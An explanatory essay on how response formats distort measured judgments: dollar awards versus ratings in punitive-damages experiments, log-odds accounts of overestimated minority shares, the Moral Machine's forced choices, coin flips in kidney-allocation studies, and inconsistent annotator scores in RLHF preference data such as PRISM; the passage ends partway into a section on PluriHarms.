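Punitive damages are sums a wrongdoer must pay on top of compensation, to punish them and deter others. Critics of American courts complain that these awards are unpredictable. Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, looked for the cause in an experiment funded by Exxon. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) describes the same experiment for lawyers.

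The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a county in Texas. Each read ten short cases in which an injured customer was suing a company, and was told to assume that the customer had already won $200,000 in compensation. One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, a second rated how much punishment it deserved, and a third decided how many dollars it should pay in punitive damages. Both ratings ran from 0 to 6. On the punishment scale, 0 meant "no punishment" and 6 meant "punished extremely severely" (Sunstein, 2024, *The outrage heuristic*). The researchers also varied the size of the company and, in four of the cases, the severity of the injury, which made 28 versions.

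Different social groups agreed almost perfectly about punishment. Across the 28 versions, the average ratings of men and women correlated at .97, as did those of Black and white participants. The correlation between people under 30 and people over 50 was .99. But averaging over a large group hides how much its members disagree, and a jury has only 12 members. So the researchers simulated juries by drawing 12 answers at random for each version and treating the median as the verdict. They then drew a second jury for each version and checked how well the two sets of verdicts matched.

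| What the jury decided | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage (0 to 6) | .87 | .95 |
| Punishment (0 to 6) | .89 | .97 |
| Dollars | .42 | .80 |

In one version of a case about a plaintiff called Joan, the middle 95% of simulated juries awarded anything from $175,000 to $12.5 million.

The contrast between ratings and dollars is real, but these correlations probably overstate it. A few enormous awards can dominate a correlation in dollars. Sunstein and colleagues accept that awards are fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, where going from $10,000 to $100,000 counts as much as going from $1 million to $10 million, but they reply that companies have to pay the actual dollar amount. The ratings correlate highly partly because some cases are easy to rank. The mildest case averaged about 0.5 for punishment and the worst about 5, so almost any jury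 would put those two in the right order. Twelve of the 28 versions averaged between 4.7 and 5.14, and the overall correlation is a poor guide to whether juries would agree on the order of those twelve.

### A private unit for every juror

The researchers attribute the problem to the dollar scale, which has a meaningful zero but no upper end, and no indication of what $1 million stands for. The rating scales, by contrast, had a verbal description at each end.

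Psychologists use similar open-ended scales to study how people perceive loudness or brightness. They usually play one sound, assign it a number such as 5, and ask participants to rate other sounds in proportion. That number is called a modulus, and without one, people choose their own. One listener may rate two sounds 200 and 500, while another rates them 10 and 25. Both hear the second sound as two and a half times as loud as the first, but the first listener's numbers are twenty times as high. The researchers describe jurors who set punitive damages as "scaling without a modulus".

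Suppose two jurors agree that the second of three cases is five times as bad as the first and the third is twenty times as bad as the first, but juror B's dollar award in each case is a hundred times as large as juror A's.

| Case | Juror A | Juror B | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | $10,000 | $1,000,000 | $505,000 | $100,000 |
| Serious | $50,000 | $5,000,000 | $2,525,000 | $500,000 |
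| Grave | $200,000 | $20,000,000 | $10,100,000 | $2,000,000 |

In court, different juries decide different cases. If people like juror B hear the mild case and people like juror A hear the serious one, the company in the mild case pays $1 million and the company in the serious case pays $200,000, even though all the jurors agree about which company behaved worse.

Averaging the two jurors' awards keeps the cases in order, but juror A's awards barely affect the result. If she reversed them, awarding $200,000 in the mild case and $10,000 in the grave one, the averages would be $600,000 and $10,005,000, almost the same as before. The geometric mean, which for two awards is the square root of their product, gives both jurors equal weight. After juror A's reversal, it would be about $447,000 in both cases, as one would expect when two jurors disagree completely. However, the geometric mean is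 zero if anyone awards nothing, whatever the others award, and the typical simulated jury awarded nothing in the mildest case.

The evidence for private units is somewhat indirect, because different people gave the ratings and the dollar amounts. Sunstein and colleagues cite better support from an experiment by Michael Saks and others on compensation for pain and suffering. Some participants learned the average award for the type of injury, some learned the range that covered 80% of awards, and some saw the awards in four similar cases. Each kind of information sharply reduced the spread of awards, as expected if jurors had lacked a common unit. In *Noisy Law*, Sunstein (2025) names other areas of law that may have the same problem, such as fines for environmental harm and damages for libel.

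### Turning ratings back into dollars

Because courts still need a sum of money, Sunstein and colleagues suggest letting jurors rate how much punishment a company deserves and then converting the rating into dollars with a fixed formula. They used their own data to estimate one formula for medium-sized companies and another for large ones, and compared the results with the median award of everyone who had judged the same case. Converted ratings came closer to this median than the awards of simulated dollar juries did in 25 of the 28 case versions. In the typical version, the dollar juries' error was more than twice as large. In one of Joan's cases, the error was about $913,000 for dollar juries and $402,000 for converted ratings.

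The comparison favors the formula somewhat, since the researchers fitted it to the same 28 medians they used to test it. The comparison also treats the median award as the target, and that median depends on the units people happened to choose. Such a formula can give similar cases the same award, but it can't show that the amount is right. Sunstein and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary people don't know what a given sum would do to a company, and they consider having experts set the conversion instead.

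Real juries also deliberate, unlike the simulated ones. In a later experiment with about 3,000 people, Sunstein and his collaborators had groups of six agree on a verdict. In a case about a man who nearly drowned on a defective yacht, the median individual award was $450,000 before discussion and the median jury award was $1 million. In 27% of cases, the group awarded at least as much as its most severe member had wanted beforehand. Discussion had reduced errors in the Linda problem, where someone who sees the right answer can demonstrate it to the others, but jurors cannot demonstrate that a particular dollar amount is correct.

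### How 1% becomes 9%

Percentages have the same units for everyone, since 20% always means one in five. Yet people's estimates of population shares are often far off. In 2022 polls by the survey company YouGov, Americans guessed on average that 21% of adults were transgender and 30% were gay or lesbian. The true figures were about 0.6% and 3%. People also underestimate the size of large groups, such as white or Christian Americans.

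Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, argue that most of the error in such estimates does not depend on which group is being estimated. People make the same kind of error when they estimate the share of black dots on a screen or of the letter A in a string of letters. Journalists and many researchers have instead taken the error as a sign of prejudice or misleading media coverage.

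Their explanation has two parts. First, people who are unsure of a quantity combine what they know about it with what they would expect in general. Someone who sees three very tall trees of an unfamiliar species should guess that the species is tall, but not quite that tall, because those three may be unusual. Likewise, someone who has hardly ever met a Cambodian American might conclude that the group is small, but allow for having met or recognized fewer than her share. She will then overestimate the group, which makes up about 0.07% of the population. Adjusting toward a general expectation, or prior, reduces errors overall, although it makes guesses too high for small groups and too low for large ones.

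Second, people seem to think of proportions in terms of odds, and on a logarithmic scale. The odds of a share are the share divided by the remainder, so a share of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, or logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)).

On this scale, 6% is about as far from 20% as 20% is from 50%. If g is the weight that people give to their own information, the account predicts

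logit(estimate) = g·logit(true share) + (1 − g)·logit(prior).

The formula assumes that people's information is correct on average. They report what they know if g is 1 and the prior if g is 0. Suppose g is 0.5 and the prior is 50%, which has log-odds of zero. A true share of 1% has odds of 1 to 99 and log-odds of −4.60. Half of that is −2.30, which corresponds to odds of about 1 to 10, or an estimate of 9%. The same calculation gives the following estimates for other shares.

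| True share | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 3% | 9% | 19% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 91% |

The smallest groups come out many times too large, even though nobody in this example holds a false belief about any particular group.

### How well the formula fits

Landy and colleagues tested the formula on two existing surveys. In the first, from 2014, the polling firm Ipsos MORI asked 11,527 people in 14 countries to estimate the population shares of seven groups in their own country, including immigrants, Muslims, Christians and people over 65. Of the 98 average estimates (one per group per country), 95 were wrong in the expected direction. The estimates typically differed from the true shares by 17 percentage points (root mean square) and from the formula's predictions by 6. In the second survey, 38,339 people in 20 European countries estimated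 the share of residents born abroad. Their estimates typically differed from the true shares by 9 points and from the formula's predictions by 5.

Landy and colleagues fitted g and the prior to these same answers, so some improvement was certain. This matters little for the Ipsos survey, because two adjustable numbers can't do much to match 98 averages unless the averages follow a common curve. The European result is less impressive because it concerns a single question, and people in 19 of the 20 countries guessed too high, so lowering every estimate by the same amount might have worked nearly as well.

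A good fit to national averages also doesn't prove that individuals adjust their answers in this way, because a similar pattern could appear if some of them answered at random.

*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 100,170 estimates from 22 countries. It reports that the general account explained the estimates far better than attitudes to particular groups did. People made the same errors about the share of Americans who have a valid passport or own a washing machine.

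In this account, a low g reflects uncertainty. Someone who was certain that 1% of the population belonged to a group would have no reason to say 9%. The survey answers therefore show that people don't know the true figures, but not that they hold a specific false belief, such as that one American in five is transgender.

### Fear and familiarity

In the Ipsos survey, people in all 14 countries overestimated the number of immigrants, in some cases by a factor of eight. The older explanations would attribute this to people fearing immigrants, or often encountering them in person or in the media. But most of the estimates were lower than the formula predicts for a group of that size. If something about immigrants in particular affects the answers, it seems to lower them.

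Fear could still explain why some people give higher estimates than others. The Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered* describes research by Rebecca Ponce de Leon, Jacqueline Rifkin and Richard Larrick, who found that people exaggerate the presence of groups that seem to threaten their values. Landy and colleagues do not dispute that people who feel more threatened by minorities give higher estimates of their size, but point out that these people may just be less certain of the numbers. Asking the same people how common washing machines are would help test this, since uncertainty should distort both estimates, while fear should distort only the estimate for the threatening group.

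Kardosh and Sklar (2026), in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, argue that part of the error arises earlier, when people look at a crowd. They cite their own experiments, in which participants saw sets of Black and white faces and estimated each group's share. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was significantly above 50%. A pull toward a prior of 50% or less cannot produce an average above 50%. In another experiment, where one group made up 25% of the faces, participants overestimated its share more when that group was Black than when it was white.

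Kardosh and Sklar conclude that people notice and remember more members of minorities because minorities stand out. Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) had already objected, in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups*, that people overestimate anything rare, including blue marbles among red ones, and that the claim about social minorities rested only on the experiment with 25%. Kardosh and Sklar now also report a preregistered replication of that experiment, which gave the same result, but they accept that both mechanisms probably contribute. Participants in their experiments could see the faces, whereas survey respondents have to estimate the makeup of a whole country, most of which they haven't seen, so uncertainty probably matters more in surveys.

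### What a better scale repairs and what it loses

A bounded scale with labels keeps people's private units from differing a hundredfold, but one person's 4 may still be another person's 5. In the damages experiment, women and men ranked the cases almost identically, but women's punishment ratings were 0.37 points higher on average. The women might have been more severe, or might have used higher numbers for the same opinion. Analysts often remove such differences by subtracting each person's average rating from their answers. This is harmless if people differ only in how they use the scale, but it erases any real difference in severity. Here the difference was probably at least partly real, because women who rated outrage or awarded dollars also gave higher figures than men did.

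Ratings can also miss things that jurors care about. The size of the company made no significant difference to the ratings of outrage or punishment, but the average award was about $1,010,000 against large companies and about $526,000 against medium-sized ones. Presumably people thought it takes a larger award to punish a large company equally. A rating of 5 doesn't reflect this difference, so Sunstein and colleagues needed separate formulas for the two sizes.

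People also tend toward the middle of a bounded scale when they have nothing to compare a case with, and real jurors normally see only one case. Every participant judged one case before seeing the other nine. Serious cases seemed less serious, and mild cases less mild, when participants judged them alone than when they judged them alongside the others.

Rankings avoid units, and they preserve much of what people know about population shares. YouGov notes that Americans generally put groups in about the right order of size even when their percentages are far off. But a ranking doesn't show how strongly people feel. Suppose two jurors rate company X at 4 and company Y at 3, while a third rates X at 0 and Y at 6. Two of the three rank X as worse, yet Y has the higher average rating, 4 against 2.7. If all three mean the same thing by each number, the average is the better guide. Otherwise, the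 ranking is safer. Developers face the same choice when they ask annotators either to rate chatbot answers or to compare them. A ranking also doesn't show whether even the worst company on the list deserves punishment.

Reference examples keep the numerical scale and give people a common unit, but the choice of examples affects the answers. In 2025 YouGov asked 3,906 Americans to estimate the size of five groups. Half of them first read that 3% of adults is about the population of Washington State, and that 20% is about the population of California and Illinois combined. The examples generally lowered the estimates. Estimates became more accurate for transgender people and gun owners but less accurate for pet owners and car owners, and the average error across all five groups rose. Respondents may have inferred from the examples that most of the answers would be small, much as people in the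 television study took the middle of the scale for the typical amount of viewing. YouGov did not test examples from the upper half of the range.

In a courtroom, the examples may come from someone with a stake in the outcome. Sunstein and colleagues cite experiments in which jurors awarded more when the plaintiff asked for more. If every plaintiff asked for the same amount, awards might become quite predictable, but they would depend on a figure that one side picked.

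## The Moral Machine: what a forced choice leaves out

Many surveys offer only two answers, and a respondent may want to give neither. The Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, was one such survey. Its results suggested that people want cars to favor the young over the old and executives over the homeless, but users had no way to say that cars should treat everyone equally.

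### Forty million decisions

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In one dilemma, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly people crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Users clicked on the outcome they preferred.

The dilemmas varied nine attributes. Six described the potential victims: their number, age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were humans or pets. The other three were whether the potential victims were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Each session had 13 dilemmas, two on each of the first six attributes and one entirely random.

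Because the program varied the attributes at random, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one by averaging over the others, a method called conjoint analysis. The probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing old ones. If users must choose between a young group and an old one, the two probabilities add up to 1, so users spared the young about 75% of the time. Only the preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer were similarly strong. Users had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people. The preference for people of higher status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality.

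These results conflict with ethical rules that a German government commission proposed in 2017, which prohibit distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why, and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child. But they did not say that governments should follow the public, and they acknowledged that their users were self-selected.

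### Adding an option for equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that the Moral Machine's forced-choice format had produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how carmakers should program self-driving cars, with a separate question for each attribute. About half of the participants had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also answer that the car should treat the lives of both groups equally.

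When participants were forced to choose, their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7% chose to save women. But when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did so for gender and about 80% for age. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except the one about saving many people or few.

The new option did not mention killing, which might have made it more attractive, so in a second study, with 843 Americans, the option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. When the people at risk differed in gender, 92.6% chose this option, compared with 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. But when the choice was between people who obeyed the law and people who broke it, 53.1% wanted the car to spare the law-abiding.

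In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, and 89.9% chose it. The other car's decisions also depended on personal features, including age, gender and status. This question left out an option too, because participants could not choose a car that protects children but ignores status.

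Bigman and Gray conclude that the Moral Machine made people look more willing to discriminate than they are. They point out that if the website had made users choose between Black and white victims, the totals might have shown a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want cars that discriminate by race.

### The case for forcing a choice

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues said they were studying emergencies in which a car cannot save everyone. Designers then need to know how much each consideration counts when it conflicts with others. Suppose someone wants cars to protect children, spare people who obey the law and save as many lives as possible. These aims conflict when a child runs into the road illegally and the car can avoid him only by killing two adults. Asking her to choose between whole crashes can show what she wants in that case, while asking about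 each aim separately won't.

They also argued that users could express a wish for equality indirectly. Each dilemma involved at least two attributes, so anyone who thought age should not matter could decide based on another attribute. If millions of users had done this, the estimated effect of age would have been close to zero.

Their other main objection was to the wording of the new option. The first two options referred to killing, while the third referred only to treating lives equally. An equally accurate wording would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used less flattering wording in their second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. They also recruited participants differently for that study, so the wording may not explain the whole drop.

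Finally, the reply presented unpublished data from a part of the website where users could set a slider for each attribute. The age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant equal treatment. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the most common setting favored the young on age and equal treatment on gender and fitness. The slider results clearly contradicted the crash dilemma results only on social status. Users favored people of higher status in the dilemmas but most often chose equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues accepted that the dilemmas may have revealed a bias that users would not want cars to act on.

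The sliders are weaker evidence about age than the number of users suggests. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on earlier choices. Someone who had mostly spared children had to drag the slider back to say that age should not count, and people often move too little from a starting point. The starting positions make the result for status more convincing, since they would generally have favored people of higher status.

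### The rule people endorse and the way they lean

People's answers show which rule they endorse when equal treatment is an option, but only how they would break a tie when they are forced to choose. Someone who wants cars to ignore gender may still choose to save the woman if the only alternative is to save the man.

Bigman and Gray's figures suggest that most people lean toward saving women but prefer equal treatment when they can choose it. When people could choose to treat men and women equally, 97.9% did. If such people had no leaning and picked at random when forced, at most 51% of the forced group would have saved women, but 87.7% did. The forced answers therefore reflect a real leaning, but they don't show that people want cars to act on it.

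A car that has to hit someone can still ignore gender. It could spare the larger group, or stay on course if the groups are the same size. Forced choices are easier to justify for factors that people do want cars to consider, such as the number of lives and perhaps whether pedestrians are obeying the law. Designers have to weigh these factors against each other, and they cannot learn how from separate questions about each one.

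The argument that users could ignore an attribute also has a weakness, because ignoring it can lead to the same choices as wanting equal treatment. Suppose one user insists that cars spare men and women equally often, and another doesn't care about gender. When a car can spare only a man or a woman, the first user has to let one of them die, so she may save men half of the time and women the other half. The second user may make the same choices. Flanigan and Si (2026) analyze such cases mathematically in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* and show that some priorities about a rule as a whole can't be detected from choices between two outcomes, even if the researcher knows that people may hold them.

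The forced choice also leaves out what people would buy. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier research in which participants said a car should value its occupants and pedestrians equally, but that they would rather buy one that put its occupants first.

### Flipping a coin for a kidney

When two patients need the same kidney, a hospital could choose between them at random. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between hypothetical patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of young dependents. Sixty participants had to pick a patient in each of 15 pairs. Another 62 could also choose to flip a coin, and they did so 30% of the time.

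Researchers might drop these coin flips or count each one as half a vote for each patient. The table shows how often participants favored the more popular patient in each pair.

| | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Coin flips allowed, then dropped | 89% |
| Choice forced | 83% |
| Coin flips allowed, then split equally | 77% |

Neither method reproduces the forced-choice result, which would require about 71% of the coin flips to go to the more popular patient. People who want to flip a coin therefore seem to lean one way when they have to choose, though less strongly than people lean toward saving women in a crash.

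McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people sometimes flip a coin even when they don't consider the patients equivalent. They may find both deserving, see strong reasons on each side, or not want to play God. The vote counts alone don't show whether people had one of these motives or a slight preference that seemed too weak to decide who gets a kidney.

### The same dilemma on another day

The Moral Machine drew on about 26 million possible dilemmas, so users almost never saw the same one twice, and nobody can tell whether they would have repeated their answers. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do so when choosing between kidney patients. Its larger study analyzed answers from 52 people who took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared twice in every session,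 with the order of the patients and their features varied to make the repetition harder to notice.

In the three pairs where nearly everyone preferred the same patient, participants gave their own most common answer at least 99% of the time. In the three controversial pairs, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time has a 24% chance (2 × 0.86 × 0.14) of giving two different answers when asked the same question twice. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six pairs the same way every time.

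Participants took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste does not seem to explain those answers. They changed their answers most often when the two patients had similar priority, judging by the weight each participant's choices overall gave to the patients' features. Such a participant may be indifferent and pick either patient, in which case her views have not changed. Or her answers may be non-attitudes, with no opinion behind them.

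Boerstler and colleagues also trained a statistical model on each participant's answers from each session. Models of the same person, trained on different sessions, agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. People seem to agree with themselves only slightly more than with others. However, the models are imperfect, and agreed on only 89% of pairs even when the researchers simulated someone who always followed the same rule.

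*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger follow-up with 404 people. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some relied on fewer features of the patients over time, while others seemed to change their answers at random. A person who considers fewer features may have worked out what matters to her or may be tired of the task, and her choices alone don't show which. A developer should use her later answers if she has worked out what matters to her, but the earlier ones are probably better if she is tired.

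### Undecided answers in research on AI

Letting people say they are undecided could also make their preferences easier to learn. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that such answers can considerably reduce the number of questions needed, because they show where the considerations on each side are closely balanced. But real respondents might also say they are undecided to avoid a difficult question.

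AI models do not necessarily choose a coin flip in the same cases as people. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) let language models from 2024 and 2025 flip a coin instead of picking a patient, and the models rarely did. After the researchers fine-tuned four smaller models on 3,960 human decisions, those models chose the coin more often, but over 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the human had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75% of the human coin flips.

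These figures don't prove that the models failed to learn which cases make people hesitate. The models saw only the patients' descriptions, not who was deciding. Suppose people flip a coin 30% of the time for every pair of patients, and a model learns to do the same. Even though the model has the rate right, 70% of its coin flips will fall where the human chose a patient, and it will choose a patient in 70% of the cases where the human flipped a coin. A fairer test would compare how often people and models flip a coin for each pair.

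Researchers also have to decide how to treat undecided answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets language models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas. It reports how often they do so, but excludes those answers when it ranks the models' values. In the kidney experiment, leaving out the coin flips made people's preferences look stronger than forcing a choice did. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) instead adds a compromise and a reframed alternative to the two original options. Five people judge each dilemma, and the most popular option provisionally counts as the human preference, although with four options it can win with only two votes.

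Other researchers still use the Moral Machine's original results as a standard. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses its country scores, including those for favoring people of higher status, to audit robots run by language models. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures language models' alignment with people by how closely the models match the nine preferences estimated from the forced choices. By this measure, a model that ignores social status counts as less aligned than an otherwise identical model that favors executives over homeless people as much as the website's users did. Yet when those users could set a slider for status, their most common choice was to treat both groups equally.

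## When annotators rate the same chatbot answer twice

Researchers in the kidney experiments asked people the same question several times, so they could see how often the answers changed. AI developers usually ask an annotator about each chatbot answer only once and treat her reply as a record of what she prefers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* that many such replies may not reflect a preference at all. They want developers to check this before deciding how to combine the views of annotators who disagree.

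Survey research gives good reasons for this concern. The figures Ghafouri and colleagues report from AI data are less convincing because several of them count reasonable answers as inconsistent.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four classes.

| Class | What lies behind the answer | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Exclude it or give it less weight |
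| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task, a misused scale or a lapse of attention | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not a firm one | Train on it |

The political scientist Philip Converse introduced the idea of a non-attitude in 1964. He compared what the same people said about the same policy issues at different times. For many people and many issues, the correlation between earlier and later answers was close to zero, as if they had answered at random. People with no opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

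The idea of a constructed preference comes mainly from the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that people often build a preference while answering instead of recalling one. They may have several relevant considerations in mind and use whichever comes up first. For example, a chatbot asked whether Kanye West is a good role model gave a neutral reply, which an annotator could find balanced on one occasion and evasive on another.

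It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether someone had no opinion or formed one on the spot. The German students asked about an invented "educational contribution" had no earlier view of it, yet the preceding question influenced their answers in a sensible way.

### Four tests, and what they miss

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether an annotator is consistent:

- Temporal consistency: she rates the same item similarly at different times.
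- Framing consistency: she rates two wordings of the same content similarly.
- Order consistency: her preference stays the same when the options appear in a different order.
- Cross-item consistency: she takes similar positions on different items that involve the same value.

Failing the temporal test is taken as a sign of non-attitudes, and failing the framing test as a sign of constructed preferences. Two ratings on a 100-point scale count as agreeing if they are within 15 points of each other. Someone who moved the slider at random both times would pass about 28% of the time.

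None of these tests can detect when annotators interpret the instructions differently from one another, if each annotator's interpretation stays the same. Suppose a student tells a chatbot that she has failed an exam. One answer lists the rules for retaking it, and the other consoles her. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean informative gives the rules 80 and the consolation 40. Another, who takes it to mean emotionally supportive, gives the rules 40 and the consolation 80. Each would repeat her own scores next week, or if the prompt were reworded, and would favor the same kind of answer in other conversations. Both pass every test because each test compares an annotator's ratings only with her own other ratings. Both answers average 60, and a developer might conclude that the annotators have different values when they only interpret "helpful" differently.

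Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They suggest interviewing annotators about how they understood the criteria, or checking whether an item works differently for different groups (differential item functioning). They also recommend replacing "helpful" with narrower questions, such as whether an answer is accurate and complete.

### One greeting, three scores

For the temporal test, Ghafouri and colleagues used PRISM, the public dataset with the question about South Africa's president. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and 1,396 of them chatted with 21 language models about topics of their choice. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them.

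Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in which the same person had rated nearly the same content twice. In 136 of them (19.9%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. In 44 of these pairs, the prompt, the answer and the model were identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, someone wrote "Hello" and the chatbot replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same annotator rated this reply 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

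An annotator can give the same answer two scores 15 points apart without changing her opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues chose 15 points as their threshold because it is about one standard deviation of the shifts in annotators' scores, and they say it separates substantial differences from ordinary noise. But if the shifts follow a bell curve, about a third of them exceed one standard deviation. Suppose an annotator's opinion stays the same, but her score varies around it with a standard deviation of 10 points each time she places the slider. Two of her scores for the same answer will differ by 15 points or more 29% of the time. Imprecision of this kind could account for the 19.9%, though not for a jump from 10 to 100.

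The two answers also differed at least slightly in 71 of the 136 pairs, and different answers can deserve different scores. They were identical in the other 65.

### How the answers got their labels

Ghafouri and colleagues report that content type strongly predicted the class. All 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, were non-attitudes, compared with none of the 18 cases involving subjective questions, contested values or writing tasks. They take this as evidence that their classes capture real distinctions.

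However, the classes depend partly on content. To classify a case, the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about such content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classed inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that content "informed but did not dictate" the label. This influence is enough to produce a strong association between content and class, even if the classes don't correspond to anything in annotators' minds.

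The labels also don't follow from the proposed tests, a problem that Ghafouri and colleagues do not discuss. All 44 cases failed the temporal consistency test, and failing it is supposed to indicate a non-attitude. But the researchers called 14 of them constructed preferences because they could think of good reasons for both a high and a low score. They concede that an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may look the same in the data.

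The single genuine preference among the 44 does not mean that genuine preferences are rare. The researchers examined only pairs with large differences, which excluded anyone who gave the same answer similar scores. They say they cannot estimate how common each class is among consistent answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone doesn't explain the inconsistencies, because they persist among annotators who pass attention checks and depend on wording and content. The link with content only weakly supports this argument, for the reason just given. But two of their own examples look like carelessness. In both, the chatbot only repeated the user's message. Annotators rated this useless reply 47 on one occasion and 1 on another in the first example, and 91 and 50 in the second.

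### What stood next to the answer

PRISM's participants rated answers together, but Ghafouri and colleagues treat the repeated ratings as if only time had passed between them. In the opening turn of a conversation, participants saw up to four answers from different models. The model they rated highest continued the conversation, and in each later turn they saw two of its answers. Kirk and colleagues hid the numbers to keep people from tying their scores to earlier ones, but people could still compare answers that appeared together.

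This could partly explain the greeting's scores. "Hi there! How can I help you today?" may look excellent beside a reply that just repeats "Hello" and poor beside a warmer or more inventive one. The score of 50 may also come from an annotator not moving the slider. Kirk and colleagues found an unusual number of scores at exactly 50, which they attribute to this. Four of the nine repeated cases that Ghafouri and colleagues print as examples include a score of exactly 50.

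Some of the repeated ratings may come from the same occasion. One annotator wrote, "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice," and gave the chatbot's reply two ratings, 100 and 50. The reply mentioned investing, which the chatbot could only have picked up from earlier in the conversation, so this was not the opening turn. After that turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model, so she probably saw the same text twice on one screen, moved one slider to the top and left the other untouched at 50. The filtering steps that Ghafouri and colleagues list would not exclude such a case.

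The greeting's three scores must come from at least two turns, because no turn showed more than two answers from one model. The data are public, so anyone can check the neighboring answers. A later study, *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), prevented the slider problem by starting the slider at a random position for each image and requiring participants to click or move it before they could continue.

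Comparing neighbors also matters for training with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses choices instead of scores. If an annotator gives a greeting 10 when the alternative gets 5, and 100 when the alternative gets 80, she has preferred the greeting both times, even though her scores fail the temporal test. A better test for such training data would be whether she ranks the same set of answers in the same order when she sees them again.

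### How 20% became 56%

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of the similar pairs she rated. They conclude that inconsistency is routine and not confined to a few unreliable annotators. The median figure seems hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%.

The two figures can differ because the overall rate weights every pair equally, while the median weights every annotator equally. Suppose three annotators each rate two pairs and are inconsistent on one, and two others each rate 20 pairs and are inconsistent on three. The overall rate is 9 out of 46, or 20%, but the median annotator's rate is 50%.

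That cannot have happened here. According to earlier drafts of the paper, only 103 annotators, 26.6% of those with similar pairs, had any inconsistent pairs. If the other 73% had none, the median inconsistency rate among the same people and pairs must be zero.

The 56.4% probably comes from a much larger pool. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of them inconsistent. They do not explain why this pool is so much larger than the original 683. It averages about 31 pairs per annotator. Annotators are unlikely to have repeated themselves that often, since they chose their own topics and wrote only about 19 messages each.

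The extra pairs may have come from PRISM's opening turns, where four answers to the same message form six pairs with an identical prompt. By Kirk and colleagues' totals, participants rated an average of 3.75 answers in each of 8,011 opening turns, which makes roughly 42,000 pairs. If these are the pairs in the larger pool, the median mostly shows that people gave different scores to different answers to the same question, as PRISM had asked them to do.

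### Two wordings of one request

The framing test used a second dataset, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the United States rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI were, on a scale from 0 to 100. A question about today's weather in Seattle served as an example of 0, and one about child trafficking as an example of 100.

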